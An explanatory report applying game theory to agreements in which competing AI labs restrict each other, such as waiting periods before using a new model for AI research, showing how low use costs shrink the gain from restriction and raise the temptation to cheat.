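# When Competing AI Labs Gain from Restricting Each Other, and Why Low Use Costs Get in the Way

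## What it means for AI labs to restrict each other

In a mutual restriction agreement, rivals each limit their development or use of a capability on condition that the others do the same. Governments have made such agreements about weapons for more than a century. In 2026, people at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began asking for similar agreements about AI, especially about using AI to build more AI.

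Suppose two labs, A and B, have each just trained a new model that speeds up AI research by writing code and running experiments faster than the lab's researchers could alone. Each lab is considering a waiting period of, say, sixty days in which nobody may use the new model to build its successor. If neither lab waits, both speed up, and the gap between them stays about the same. Such labs are evenly matched, and the research speed-up is a shared capability, something each rival can already do with its own systems.

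The example is realistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and his company has adopted one of 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. AI also speeds up the company's work, though the size of the effect depends on the measure. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume tends to overstate research progress, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as The Straits Times also reports.

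Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. The lab therefore gives up only the difference between the two models for sixty days. Gould and Bostock tested the rule in a simulation of accelerating AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures come from a single simulation, but the reason behind them, that the old model is nearly as good, does not depend on its details.

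### What an agreement can limit

A lab can develop a capability, hold it, sell it, or use it internally, and an agreement can restrict any of these without restricting the others.

A limit on development delays or prevents the creation of a model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" in this sense, defining it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created. Such a limit need not affect existing models. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow, and people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

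A limit on holding would go further and require a lab to delete the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, or hand them to someone else. During the waiting period, both labs keep their new models, so either could break the agreement within hours.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates restrictions on a lab's inputs and methods, such as its computing power or its use of AI for research, from rules that make it hold a finished model back from the public for longer. A longer hold does not slow the growth of capabilities, and it may even suit the lab. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it let his team bring some plans forward by six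 months. This is one manager's remark about his own employer's product, but it describes an advantage that labs would keep under a ban on sales alone.

How much the waiting period limits internal use depends on its wording. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a lab file a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, or saved version of a model, with an auditor. The lab could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, though it could keep training it in the meantime. The post rejects a stricter version that would also block the training of the next checkpoint, partly because developers would then set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. Anthropic's 14-day rule is looser. It covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models,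 so the company may use the new model for other internal work from the first day. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule and attacks it as far too weak.

In this example, use and development overlap because the lab uses one model to develop the next. Limiting use of the current generation therefore also delays the next one.

### Use cost and development cost

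A lab pays the development cost of a capability once, but it incurs a use cost every time it uses the capability. For lab A's new model, the development cost covers the training run and the researchers' work that led up to it. A has already spent that money when it decides whether to wait, so neither choice will recover it. The use cost is what A gives up when it uses the model for AI research, which is compute (time on specialised chips), staff time, and other work it could have done instead.

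*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab as dividing a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so that more for one means less for the others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a public disclosure of that division, in which 64% goes to capability research and 19% to serving customers. The use cost arises because the lab already owns or rents the chips and cannot sell the time it uses for internal research.

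Liberty cites a figure from OpenAI, whose median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. That probably overstates the use cost in the waiting-period example, for two reasons. First, customer prices measure what the lab forgoes only if customers would have bought the capacity. Second, a researcher who can't use the new model will use compute on the old one instead, so the use cost includes only the extra compute that the new model takes.

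Developing a model costs far more than using it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Two labs that reach an agreement before training could avoid part of that kind of spending. Once both models exist, an agreement can save only the cost of use. Even an earlier ban on one internal use would probably not have saved the cost of training, because each lab wants its model for paying customers anyway.

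### The prisoner's dilemma

Most discussions of such agreements draw on the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two prisoners must each decide whether to stay silent or betray the other, without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. Two labs deciding whether to observe a waiting period face four possible outcomes.

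| | Lab B waits | Lab B uses its new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | Positions stay as they were. Neither lab pays the use cost, and both have sixty days for testing. | B pulls ahead and A falls behind. |
| **Lab A uses its new model** | A pulls ahead and B falls behind. | Positions stay about as they were. Both labs pay the use cost, and both live with whatever harm comes from using barely tested models. |

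Suppose lab A most wants to use its model while lab B waits. Its second choice is for both to wait, its third is for both to use their models, and its last is to wait while B uses its model. If B has the same preferences, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B waits, A gains a lead by using its model, and if B uses its model, A avoids falling behind by doing the same. A therefore uses its model whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both use their models even though both would prefer that neither did. The temptation to cheat is what A could gain by using its model while B waits.

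People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition which, Axios reports, acknowledges that any lab slowing down alone would lose too much. 80,000 Hours explains that in every week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. This is good evidence for the bottom half of A's ranking, A's fear of waiting alone. It is weaker evidence of how much better off the labs would be if they all waited, and an agreement depends on that gain.

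Labs make this choice again with every new model, so A can adopt a rule of waiting as long as B has always waited, and never waiting again if B cheats. B must then weigh a one-time gain against repeated losses. Suppose cheating gains B 5 points once, and each later round in which both labs use their models is 1 point worse for B than a round in which both wait. Then B benefits from cheating unless it cares about at least five later rounds. The rule works only if A notices the cheating and there are later rounds, which there won't be if one round of cheating gives B a lead that A can never close.

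Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Under the folk theorems of game theory, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than it could guarantee for itself. That can include both labs waiting every time. But it is also stable for both to use their models every time, because neither gains by being the only one to wait.

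### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

The rule that A adopted is the core of a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because the others' response to a breach would leave it worse off. A binding agreement is backed by a penalty from an outside body, such as a court or regulator. The same sixty-day wait could take either form. In annawang's proposal, a legislature sets the waiting period, and a developer that wrongly claims its model isn't covered by the rule faces a penalty. If two labs only promise each other to wait, each can rely only on the other's reaction to enforce the promise. A lab that promises to wait whatever its rivals do has not made an agreement, because its promise is unconditional.

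Some agreements need no monitoring because nobody wants to break them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* is about a different problem, keeping separately built AI systems from clashing, which it models as a choice between two concerts. Two friends prefer different concerts, but each would rather go to either one together than to any concert alone. Once they settle on one, neither gains by going elsewhere. The two labs may face a similar choice when they decide whether the sixty days should run from the first checkpoint or the last, since each may have a favourite and still prefer a common date to none. Keeping to the wait afterwards is again a prisoner's dilemma, so it does need monitoring.

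### When an agreement has no purpose

Everything so far rests on A's ranking of the four outcomes, and the ranking can fail in two ways.

The labs might not use the capability even without an agreement. If the new model is barely better at research than the old one, and customers will pay well for every hour of chip time, each lab does best to keep its new model out of research, whatever the other does. From outside, this can look just like successful restraint, but a lab that signed an agreement would be promising something it had already decided to do.

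Or one side does better when everyone uses the capability. Suppose A has far more chips than B, so that when both labs put their models to work A pulls steadily away. A has no reason to give that up. If A is 3 points better off when both use and B is 5 points worse off, an agreement to wait would still create 2 points of value overall, but A would sign only if B handed over something worth more than 3. Without some such transfer B wants the agreement and A refuses it. (If both labs do better when both use, because the research pays for itself, neither wants one.)

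### Five factors that favour cooperation

The early statement of the problem for AI companies came from three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Their subject was broader than a waiting period. A company "cooperates" in their sense if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact, and "defects" if it cuts that investment to move faster. If every company defects, they argue, each holds about the same place in the race as it would have held otherwise, with riskier systems. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely, which translate to labs A and B as follows:

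- High trust: each lab thinks it likely that the other will really wait.
- Shared upside: both labs value the outcome in which both wait, perhaps because the testing finds faults that would have hurt them.
- Low exposure: a lab that waits alone loses little.
- Low advantage: a lab that uses its model alone gains little.
- Shared downside: both labs do badly when both use their models.

Askell and colleagues treat the decision as a bet in which a company cooperates if doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. In a strict prisoner's dilemma played once, trust is not enough, because A does better by using its model even if it is certain that B will wait. Trust starts to matter when something, such as a fine, changes the payoffs so that A would rather wait if B waits. Suppose that waiting is now 2 points better for A than using its model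 if B waits, but still 6 points worse if B doesn't. A should then wait only if it thinks the chance of B waiting is above 75%. If the loss from waiting alone falls to 2 points, the threshold drops to 50%. This is why Askell and colleagues call the factors highly interrelated, and why they recommend openness about a company's plans and practices along with changes to the incentives.

They are fairly hopeful about repeated interaction. They expect single-round analyses to make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, because companies that meet again can build trust and fear retaliation. They add that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round. They also expect close competition at the front to make cooperation harder, since a small push may then be enough to take the lead. This is in some tension with the example, where mutual use is so pointless because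 the labs are evenly matched, but both can be true because a close race can increase the temptation to cheat and still leave the labs with nothing to gain when they all use the capability.

The costs that Askell and colleagues discuss at length are those of being careful: testing, delay, and products that a company decides not to build. In their setting, the company that defects saves money and time. With a waiting period, defecting also costs money, because the lab that goes ahead pays the use cost and the lab that holds back saves it. Two of their five factors can account for this. A higher use cost makes cheating less attractive (low advantage) and worsens the outcome in which both labs use their models (shared downside). But Askell and colleagues do not single out the use cost, so their list does not show what happens to an agreement when use is very cheap.

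## Why evenly matched labs can gain from a joint limit

A small model that includes the use cost shows what labs A and B from the waiting-period example could gain if both held back. The model is an illustration made for this report, and its round numbers don't represent any real company.

Labs A and B compete for a prize worth V, which covers the customers, investment and talent that go to a leading AI company. If neither lab uses its new model for research, each gets half. A lab that uses its model alone moves a share a of the prize from its rival to itself. If both use their models, the two shifts cancel and each lab again gets half. Using the model costs a lab c. Each use also does harm h to both labs, for instance by raising the chance of an accident that leads to new regulation of the whole industry. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

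| | Lab A's payoff | With V = 100, a = 0.2, c = 10, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wait** | V/2 | 50 |
| **Both use** | V/2 − c − 2h | 40 |
| **Only A uses** | (1/2 + a)V − c − h | 60 |
| **Only B uses** | (1/2 − a)V − h | 30 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the gain from restriction:

V/2 − (V/2 − c − 2h) = c + 2h

Fighting leaves the split of the prize unchanged, so an agreement can save the labs only the cost of the fight. This saving does not depend on the size of the prize or on a. In the example, it is 10 for each lab, out of a prize of 100.

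Whether they need an agreement to get that 10 depends on what each would do without one. If B waits, A does better by using its model when (1/2 + a)V − c − h is more than V/2, which simplifies to aV > c + h. If B uses its model, A does better by using its own when V/2 − c − 2h is more than (1/2 − a)V − h, which simplifies to the same thing. So each lab uses the capability, whatever it expects of the other, when

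aV > c + h

The left side is the part of the prize that a lab wins or keeps by using its model. The right side is the cost to the lab of its own use. The harm h appears once here because A controls only its own use, and twice in the gain because an agreement would also stop B's use.

In the example, aV is 20 and c + h is 10, so both labs use their models and end up with 40 each instead of the 50 they would have had if both had waited. The temptation to cheat, aV − c − h, is also 10 (60 for using alone, less 50 for waiting). If c were 25, using the model would cost a lab more than it could win, so an agreement would have no purpose. With no shared harm, therefore, the gain can approach aV but never exceed it. A fall in c hurts the prospects for an agreement because it both shrinks the gain and increases the temptation.

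The two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a similar sum. Mutual restraint preserves the countries' relative positions, and each gains from a lower risk of catastrophe (the counterpart of h) and lower development costs. Labs A and B already have their models, so they save the use cost instead of the development cost.

### How much of the race cancels out

The model assumes that labs use the capability mainly to gain at each other's expense. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify that motive. In Gan's model, three labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. A lab that develops AI better than any human scientist before its rivals do has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but if all the labs get there together, the date doesn't affect their odds. Racing labs get there in 18 months, while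 labs under a common rule would take 69 months.

Gan then asks why the labs move so fast. In the baseline, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by 0.083. If a lab were driven only by impatience and by bearing just part of the danger it creates, it would forgo a month's delay only when the delay cut the hazard by 0.0075 or less. The contest for the prize has to account for the rest. Gan did not measure the contest's share directly, but set the contest's strength to make racing labs put half their compute into research. The contest's share is therefore whatever the other two motives leave unexplained. If real labs race partly out of overconfidence or habit, the calculation attributes that to the contest too.

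In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule. The result carries over to the two-lab model, where a would be 0 and neither A nor B would accept c for no gain. Real releases are late and incomplete, as Gan says, and foreign rivals can read them.

### The same problem in sport

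*The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen 2004) analyses this structure in sport, using two-player games to explain why athletes take drugs. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen 2023) restates the basic game. Two equally good athletes each decide whether to take a drug before a contest. If neither does, each has an even chance of winning the prize. If only one does, that athlete is certain to win. If both do, the chances are even again, but each now bears an expected cost, which depends on the drug's ill effects and the risk of exposure.

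Doping by two athletes fits the two-lab model with h = 0 and a = 1/2, because an athlete who dopes alone takes the whole prize. If half the prize is worth more than the expected cost of doping, both athletes dope and neither gains an advantage over the other. An effective ban would save each of them that cost.

Haugen also concludes that anti-doping work that has little effect may leave athletes worse off than no anti-doping work at all. The same can happen to the labs in the example. Suppose a regulator fines research use of untested models, and the fine raises c from 10 to 15. A lab still gains 20 from using its models, which is more than c, so both labs keep using them and each ends up with 35 instead of 40. They would stop only if the fine raised c above 20.

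With more than two competitors, the way the prize is divided by rank also matters. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, keep the assumption of equal athletes and find that if the prize falls by equal steps from first place to last, and all face the same expected cost, either everyone dopes or nobody does. With steeper prizes, some may dope while others stay clean. Suppose three equal labs compete for a winner-takes-all prize of 100, with a use cost of 40. One stable outcome is that two labs use the capability and average 50 − 40 = 10 each, while the third stays out and gets nothing. The third lab has no reason to join in, because its one-in-three chance of winning would be worth only 33, less than the cost. Under a joint limit, all three would do better, averaging 33 each. An agreement can therefore be useful even when one rival is already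 holding back, and that rival may want it most.

Some athletes also dislike winning unfairly. Haugen's game leaves this out, but *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) includes it. In some cases, this changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not cooperating is safer. For this to happen with labs A and B, each lab's dislike of breaking the agreement would have to outweigh the temptation of 10. Staff who believe in the waiting period might supply some of that dislike, but a lab under commercial pressure is unlikely to have enough.

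### If AI research enlarges the prize

Chwang argues in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned* that each athlete prefers a universal ban to universal doping, because doping by many raises absolute performance without improving anyone's relative performance, and only relative performance wins races. The argument applies less well to AI because customers also pay for absolute performance. A model that writes better software is worth more to them even if every rival's model has improved as much.

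Suppose, in the two-lab model, that each use of the new model also brings the lab that uses it b in new business that it does not take from its rival. The gain from restriction then becomes c + 2h − b. In the example, b = 4 reduces the gain from 10 to 6. If b is above 10, both labs prefer the outcome in which both use their models.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race of that second kind. Their two firms pay no direct cost of development and both earn more when they advance equally, so only the danger of a disaster that ends all profits can make them want to slow down. If the firms are level and exactly at the limit of what is safe, pacing together (advancing only as fast as safety does) is at least as good as racing together once the effective disaster rate reaches (1 − g)(α − β), which is the profit growth they give up by pacing. Here g is the speed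 of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race.

How much of the prize is fixed probably depends on what an agreement limits. Waiting sixty days to use a new model for research would harm customers little at first, but it would postpone every later improvement. A rule against using AI to poach a rival's engineers would do customers almost no harm, and nearly all of the gain from it would come from saving use costs.

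A limit that labs would willingly sign may still be bad for everyone else. Haugen points out that when the oil producers of OPEC agree to limit output, they solve their own prisoner's dilemma and consumers pay higher prices. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the labs' joint payoff without counting the effect on consumers. The quantity c + 2h therefore measures only the labs' incentive to sign.

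### What "roughly matched" means

So far the effects of the two labs' use have cancelled exactly. Suppose instead that A's model is somewhat better at research, so that A's use moves a + d of the prize while B's moves only a. If both use their models, A takes an extra share d. It prefers a joint wait only if

V/2 > (1/2 + d)V − c − 2h

which simplifies to c + 2h > dV. What A saves by not fighting has to be worth more than the ground it would have won. With V = 100, c = 10 and h = 0, A agrees as long as d is below 0.10, so it tolerates a mismatch of up to 10 percentage points.

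| Extra share d that A takes if both use | A's gain from a joint wait | B's gain from a joint wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.06 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.15 | −5 | 25 | 20 |

"Roughly matched" therefore means that the mismatch d is smaller than (c + 2h)/V, so a larger prize V requires a closer match. If the prize were 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, A would refuse at any mismatch above 1 percentage point. Two labs that look evenly matched to an outsider can be too unequal to agree when the prize is very large and use costs are fairly low.

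Diplomats face the same trade-off. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes rivals as weighing the shared benefit of cooperation against each side's wish for the best deal on whatever divides them. The benefit is mostly that both sides avoid the needless military spending and, more important, the risk of a crisis or war that come with competition. These correspond to c and h. Weisiger thinks the great powers show little interest in arms control partly because their leaders don't see the consequences of having no agreement as serious enough to worry about.

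Labs of unequal size can also gain from an agreement. Suppose A starts with 70 percent of the market and B with 30, those shares stay the same if both use, and use costs each lab 10. A gets 70 if both wait and 60 if both use, while B gets 30 or 20. Each gains 10 from restriction, as two equal labs would. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen 2002) models a similar contest between a favourite and an underdog, whose odds are the same when both dope as when neither does. If the drug helps each of them enough to cover its cost, both dope and bear that cost without changing their odds. If it is worth taking for the underdog but not for the favourite, each dopes some of the time. In some cases the favourite is then more likely to dope than the underdog, yet wins less often than in a clean contest.

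Equal size is also not enough for both labs to gain from a joint limit. A and B might have the same revenue, number of chips and product quality. But if A can automate much more of its research with its model than B can, A will gain a lead when both use their models this way, so it will refuse the limit.

Even at a mismatch that A accepts, A, the stronger lab, is a less reliable partner than B. Its temptation to cheat is (a + d)V − c − h, which at d = 0.06 is 16, compared with 10 for B. The agreement therefore needs to give A a stronger incentive to comply.

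Close rivals may both be strongly tempted to cheat on a joint limit, as Askell and colleagues expected. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly even, a little corner-cutting could decide who wins, so racing is the only stable outcome unless they consider a catastrophe bad enough. In the two-lab model, this corresponds to a larger a, which increases the temptation to cheat without changing the gain from restriction. Closely matched rivals also have less time to respond if one breaks the limit.

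### Paying the stronger lab to join

At d = 0.15 A refuses to wait, although the two labs together would be 20 better off if it agreed. Haugen distinguishes a strong prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation leaves each player better off, from a weak one, in which only the total improves and someone has to compensate the loser. This case is weak, because waiting would leave A 5 worse off and B 25 better off. Any payment from B to A between 5 and 25 would therefore leave both better off. If B paid 15, A would end up with 65 instead of 55, and B with 35 instead of 25.

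Such a deal is hard to make work between competitors. A could take the money and use its AI model anyway. The weaker lab would also be paying the rival it fears most, which could spend the money on chips, whereas in the theoretical model money has no effect on the race. The labs would also have to haggle over the 20, and each has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, much as Weisiger says that arms-control advocates in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must worry about seeming too eager. Finally, a competition regulator may see the deal as paying a rival not to compete.

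Paying in instalments, each conditional on good behaviour, solves the first problem only while both sides expect the instalments to continue. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper on technology races between states, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine payments in the other direction, from a leader to a laggard that agrees to stop its research. The leader pays because the laggard might otherwise catch up. As the gap widens, that threat fades, and eventually the leader can stop paying without starting a race. A laggard that expects this would do better to resume racing earlier, while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting that in turn, would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning can unravel the deal back to the first payment. But if discoveries are rare enough, the gap grows so slowly that the laggard prefers to keep collecting payments.

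Labs could also adjust the terms of the limit instead of exchanging money. Suppose a shorter wait for A let it keep 58 percent of the prize at a use cost of 2. A would then have 56, just above the 55 it gets from mutual use, and B would have 42, well above its 25 from mutual use. However, B would have to sign a document confirming that it was behind, and its investors would read it.

### Disagreement about who is ahead

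A lab's decision depends on what it believes d to be. Suppose the labs are perfectly matched, but each thinks its own new model is better and expects an extra 12 percent of the prize if both use their models. Each then expects 62 − 10 = 52 from using its model, which is more than the 50 from a joint wait, so each refuses to wait. Since neither model is actually better, both labs end up with 50 − 10 = 40.

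These mistakes are easy to make because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, AI firms' internal capabilities are often private. A lab knows how good its own unreleased model is but has to guess about its rival's. Sharing test results through an outside evaluator could correct two labs that both think they are ahead, but it could also end an agreement. A will sign if it thinks it is ahead by 5 points, but will want to leave if the evaluator then finds that the lead is 15.

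### A rising follower

A limit on development or research use also tends to freeze the positions that labs hold when it starts. In the earlier market, where A has 70 percent and B has 30, suppose B is improving fast and expects to reach 45 if both labs use the capability. After the use cost, B would have 35, which is better than the 30 it would keep under a joint wait. A would fall to 45 after the use cost, so it is keen to sign. This time the smaller lab refuses, because the d in the matching condition refers to whichever lab gains ground when both use the capability.

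In the literature, the follower is often the one reluctant to accept a limit. Roussel and colleagues find that when the gap is wider, the leader may choose to pause while the follower races on, because the follower sees a small chance of overtaking a cautious leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) loosely supports this. Its findings about race position came from exploratory analyses rather than preregistered hypotheses, and the danger in its race fell on individual players, so it had no counterpart to h.

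States without nuclear weapons made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to Stafford and Trager, they objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and the General Assembly approved the treaty only after the superpowers added two articles guaranteeing access to peaceful nuclear technology.

One remedy is to let the follower catch up first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the two firms are level, both can pause. This works in their model because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a follower that closes the gap adds no risk. If each lab's use does separate harm, as in the two-lab model, letting the follower catch up adds harm. The leader also has to give up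 its lead, which it will do only if it fears the disaster more than it values being ahead.

### When the follower is too far behind to race

In other races, inequality helps restraint. Suppose the mismatch arises because B's model is poor, so that using it moves only a − d of the prize. At d = 0.15, use would gain B 5 and cost it 10, so B does not use its model whatever A does. Even without an agreement, only A uses its model, and A gets 60 while B gets 30.

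Stafford and Trager study this possibility in a much richer model. In each period, two states, one ahead of the other, decide whether to fund AI research. Research sometimes yields a discovery, which brings immediate benefits, and sometimes causes a failure that hurts both states. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, but which one is unknown. The first state to reach it gains in every later period, while the other loses. The leader can also share older discoveries with the follower.

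This allows a bargain in which the follower stops researching and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing. The follower gets technology without developing it, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. Unlike a cash deal, this bargain can last, because sharing keeps the follower close enough that it can always threaten to race again.

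If ordinary discoveries bring small enough benefits, a large gap prevents a race. A follower that is far enough behind either drops out on its own or accepts the bargain, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the follower keeps researching no matter how far behind it is, and the leader will share only with a follower close enough to threaten it. In one of their examples, the follower refuses the bargain when it is one discovery behind, both accept at two, and the leader refuses at three or more. When they cut the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader refuses at every gap because it no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

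These results come from a draft, and some rest on computed examples. They also differ from a joint waiting period because only the follower stops, while the leader continues. The condition on ordinary discoveries is probably the hardest for AI companies to meet. A lab can sell every intermediate model it builds, so it has good reason to continue even if it has no hope of taking the lead.

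## How low use costs weaken an agreement

In the two-lab model, a lab gave up 10 out of a prize of 100 when it used its new model for research. Suppose this use cost falls to 1 while everything else stays the same (V = 100, a = 0.2, h = 0). Using the new model still wins or protects 20 for each lab, so both still use it. Each lab now ends up with 49 instead of 40. Each would get 50 if both waited, so an agreement to wait would gain each lab only 1, compared with 10 before.

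| | Formula when h = 0 | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from restriction** | c | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **Temptation to cheat** | aV − c | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| **Largest mismatch the stronger lab accepts** | c/V | 10 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| **Weight a lab must put on the next period** | 1 − c/(aV) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The agreement cost K, which covers monitoring, disclosure, legal risk and negotiation, must be subtracted from the gain in the first row. At c = 10, an agreement benefits the labs if K is below 10 for each of them, but at c = 1, K must be below 1. There is no reason for K to fall with c, since drafting a limit on a capability takes as much legal work when its use cost is low as when it is high.

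Meanwhile, the temptation to cheat nearly doubles, because a lab that breaks the agreement still takes 20 from its rival, but at a lower use cost. A, the stronger lab, now refuses to wait if it expects to pull ahead by more than 1 percentage point when both labs use their models. No lab can forecast its market share that precisely, so in practice even a slight belief that its own model is better will keep A out of the agreement.

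### How much the labs must care about the future

The last row of the table applies when the labs face the same choice again and again, and one breach ends the agreement for good. Let w be the weight that a lab puts on the next period, so that 1 point next period is worth w points today. A lab that cheats gains T, the temptation, once. From the next period on, it loses G, the gain from restriction, every time. In today's terms, those losses add up to

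wG + w²G + w³G + … = wG/(1 − w)

The lab keeps the agreement if this sum is at least T. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and collecting the terms in w gives

w ≥ T/(T + G)

Since T is aV − c − h and G is c + 2h, the use cost cancels in the denominator, which leaves

w ≥ (aV − c − h)/(aV + h)

With h = 0, lowering the use cost from 10 to 1 raises the threshold from 10/20 = 0.50 to 19/20 = 0.95.

A weight of 0.95 is demanding because w also has to cover the chance that there is no next period, for instance because one lab has already won. If that chance is the labs' only reason to discount the future, they must expect 19 more periods on average when c is 1, compared with one more when c is 10. Nineteen periods of sixty days last a little over three years, about twice as long as the whole race in Gan's baseline.

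Running costs raise the threshold further. If each lab pays K every period while the agreement lasts, it loses only G − K when the agreement ends, and the threshold becomes T/(T + G − K). At c = 1, a K of 0.5 doubles the number of further periods the labs must expect, from 19 to 38.

### Traces and outsiders

Cheap use also causes two practical problems that the formula leaves out.

Low use costs weaken an agreement partly because they make violations hard to detect. A lab that diverts a tenth of its chips to a forbidden project has to delay other work or turn customers away, and somebody will probably notice. A small project is easy to miss in the accounts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A secret project costing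 $10 million would have been about a thousandth of that.

Labs also don't keep detailed records of what their chips are doing. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan also reports that the company estimated safety work's share of its research compute, about 6 percent, by roughly labelling a single week's use. An auditor looking for low-cost use would therefore need finer records than the company keeps, which raises K as the gain shrinks.

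Companies outside the agreement can also use the capability, and more of them can afford it when the use cost c is low. Suppose an outsider's use takes a share e of the prize V from each lab that waits, but nothing from a lab that uses the capability itself. Each lab then gains c − eV from the restriction. At c = 10, the agreement is still worthwhile if the outsider takes up to 10 percent of the prize from each lab, but at c = 1 that limit falls to 1 percent.

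Many of them would use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) compares the cost of running different models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. As of November 2025, open models made up much of the low- and mid-cost range, while closed models had most of the top scores. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware in a year or less.

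These figures are from 2025, and the lag may have changed since. If it is still under a year, open models would weaken long restrictions much more than short ones. A sixty-day wait would end before open models caught up. If the signatories permanently banned some use of a model, small companies would be doing what the ban prohibits after about a year.

### The objection from unlimited use

In the two-lab model, a lab uses the capability once or not at all. This is unrealistic for much of what AI does, because a lab can run one copy of a model or a million, and it may run more when copies get cheaper. If it does, neither total spending nor the gain from an agreement to stop has to fall. This is the main objection to the argument so far, and a standard model in economics supports it.

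The economist Gordon Tullock gave his name to a contest in which each competitor's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. Suppose A buys x units of use and B buys y, both at a cost of c per unit. A's payoff is

V·x/(x + y) − cx

A keeps buying until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

V·y/(x + y)² = c

Equal labs buy equal amounts, so y = x and the left side becomes V/(4x). Each lab therefore buys x = V/(4c) units and spends

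cx = V/4

The unit cost does not affect how much each lab spends or ends up with. With a prize of 100, each lab spends 25 and ends up with 25. Its spending buys 2.5 units at c = 10 and 25 units at c = 1, but its rival buys the same number, so neither gains an advantage. If both labs agreed to use nothing, each would end up with 50, so each gains 25 from the agreement at either cost.

The labs' combined gain, 50 in this case, grows with the number of rivals and the size of the prize. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the general result that N equal competitors waste a share (N − 1)/N of the prize, which is half for two labs and two thirds for three. (Each of three labs would save only about 22, because the total is split three ways.) The wasted share does not depend on the prize's size (*Success functions in large contests*, 2024), so a prize ten times larger makes the agreement worth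 ten times as much. In the earlier model, a larger prize added nothing to the gain.

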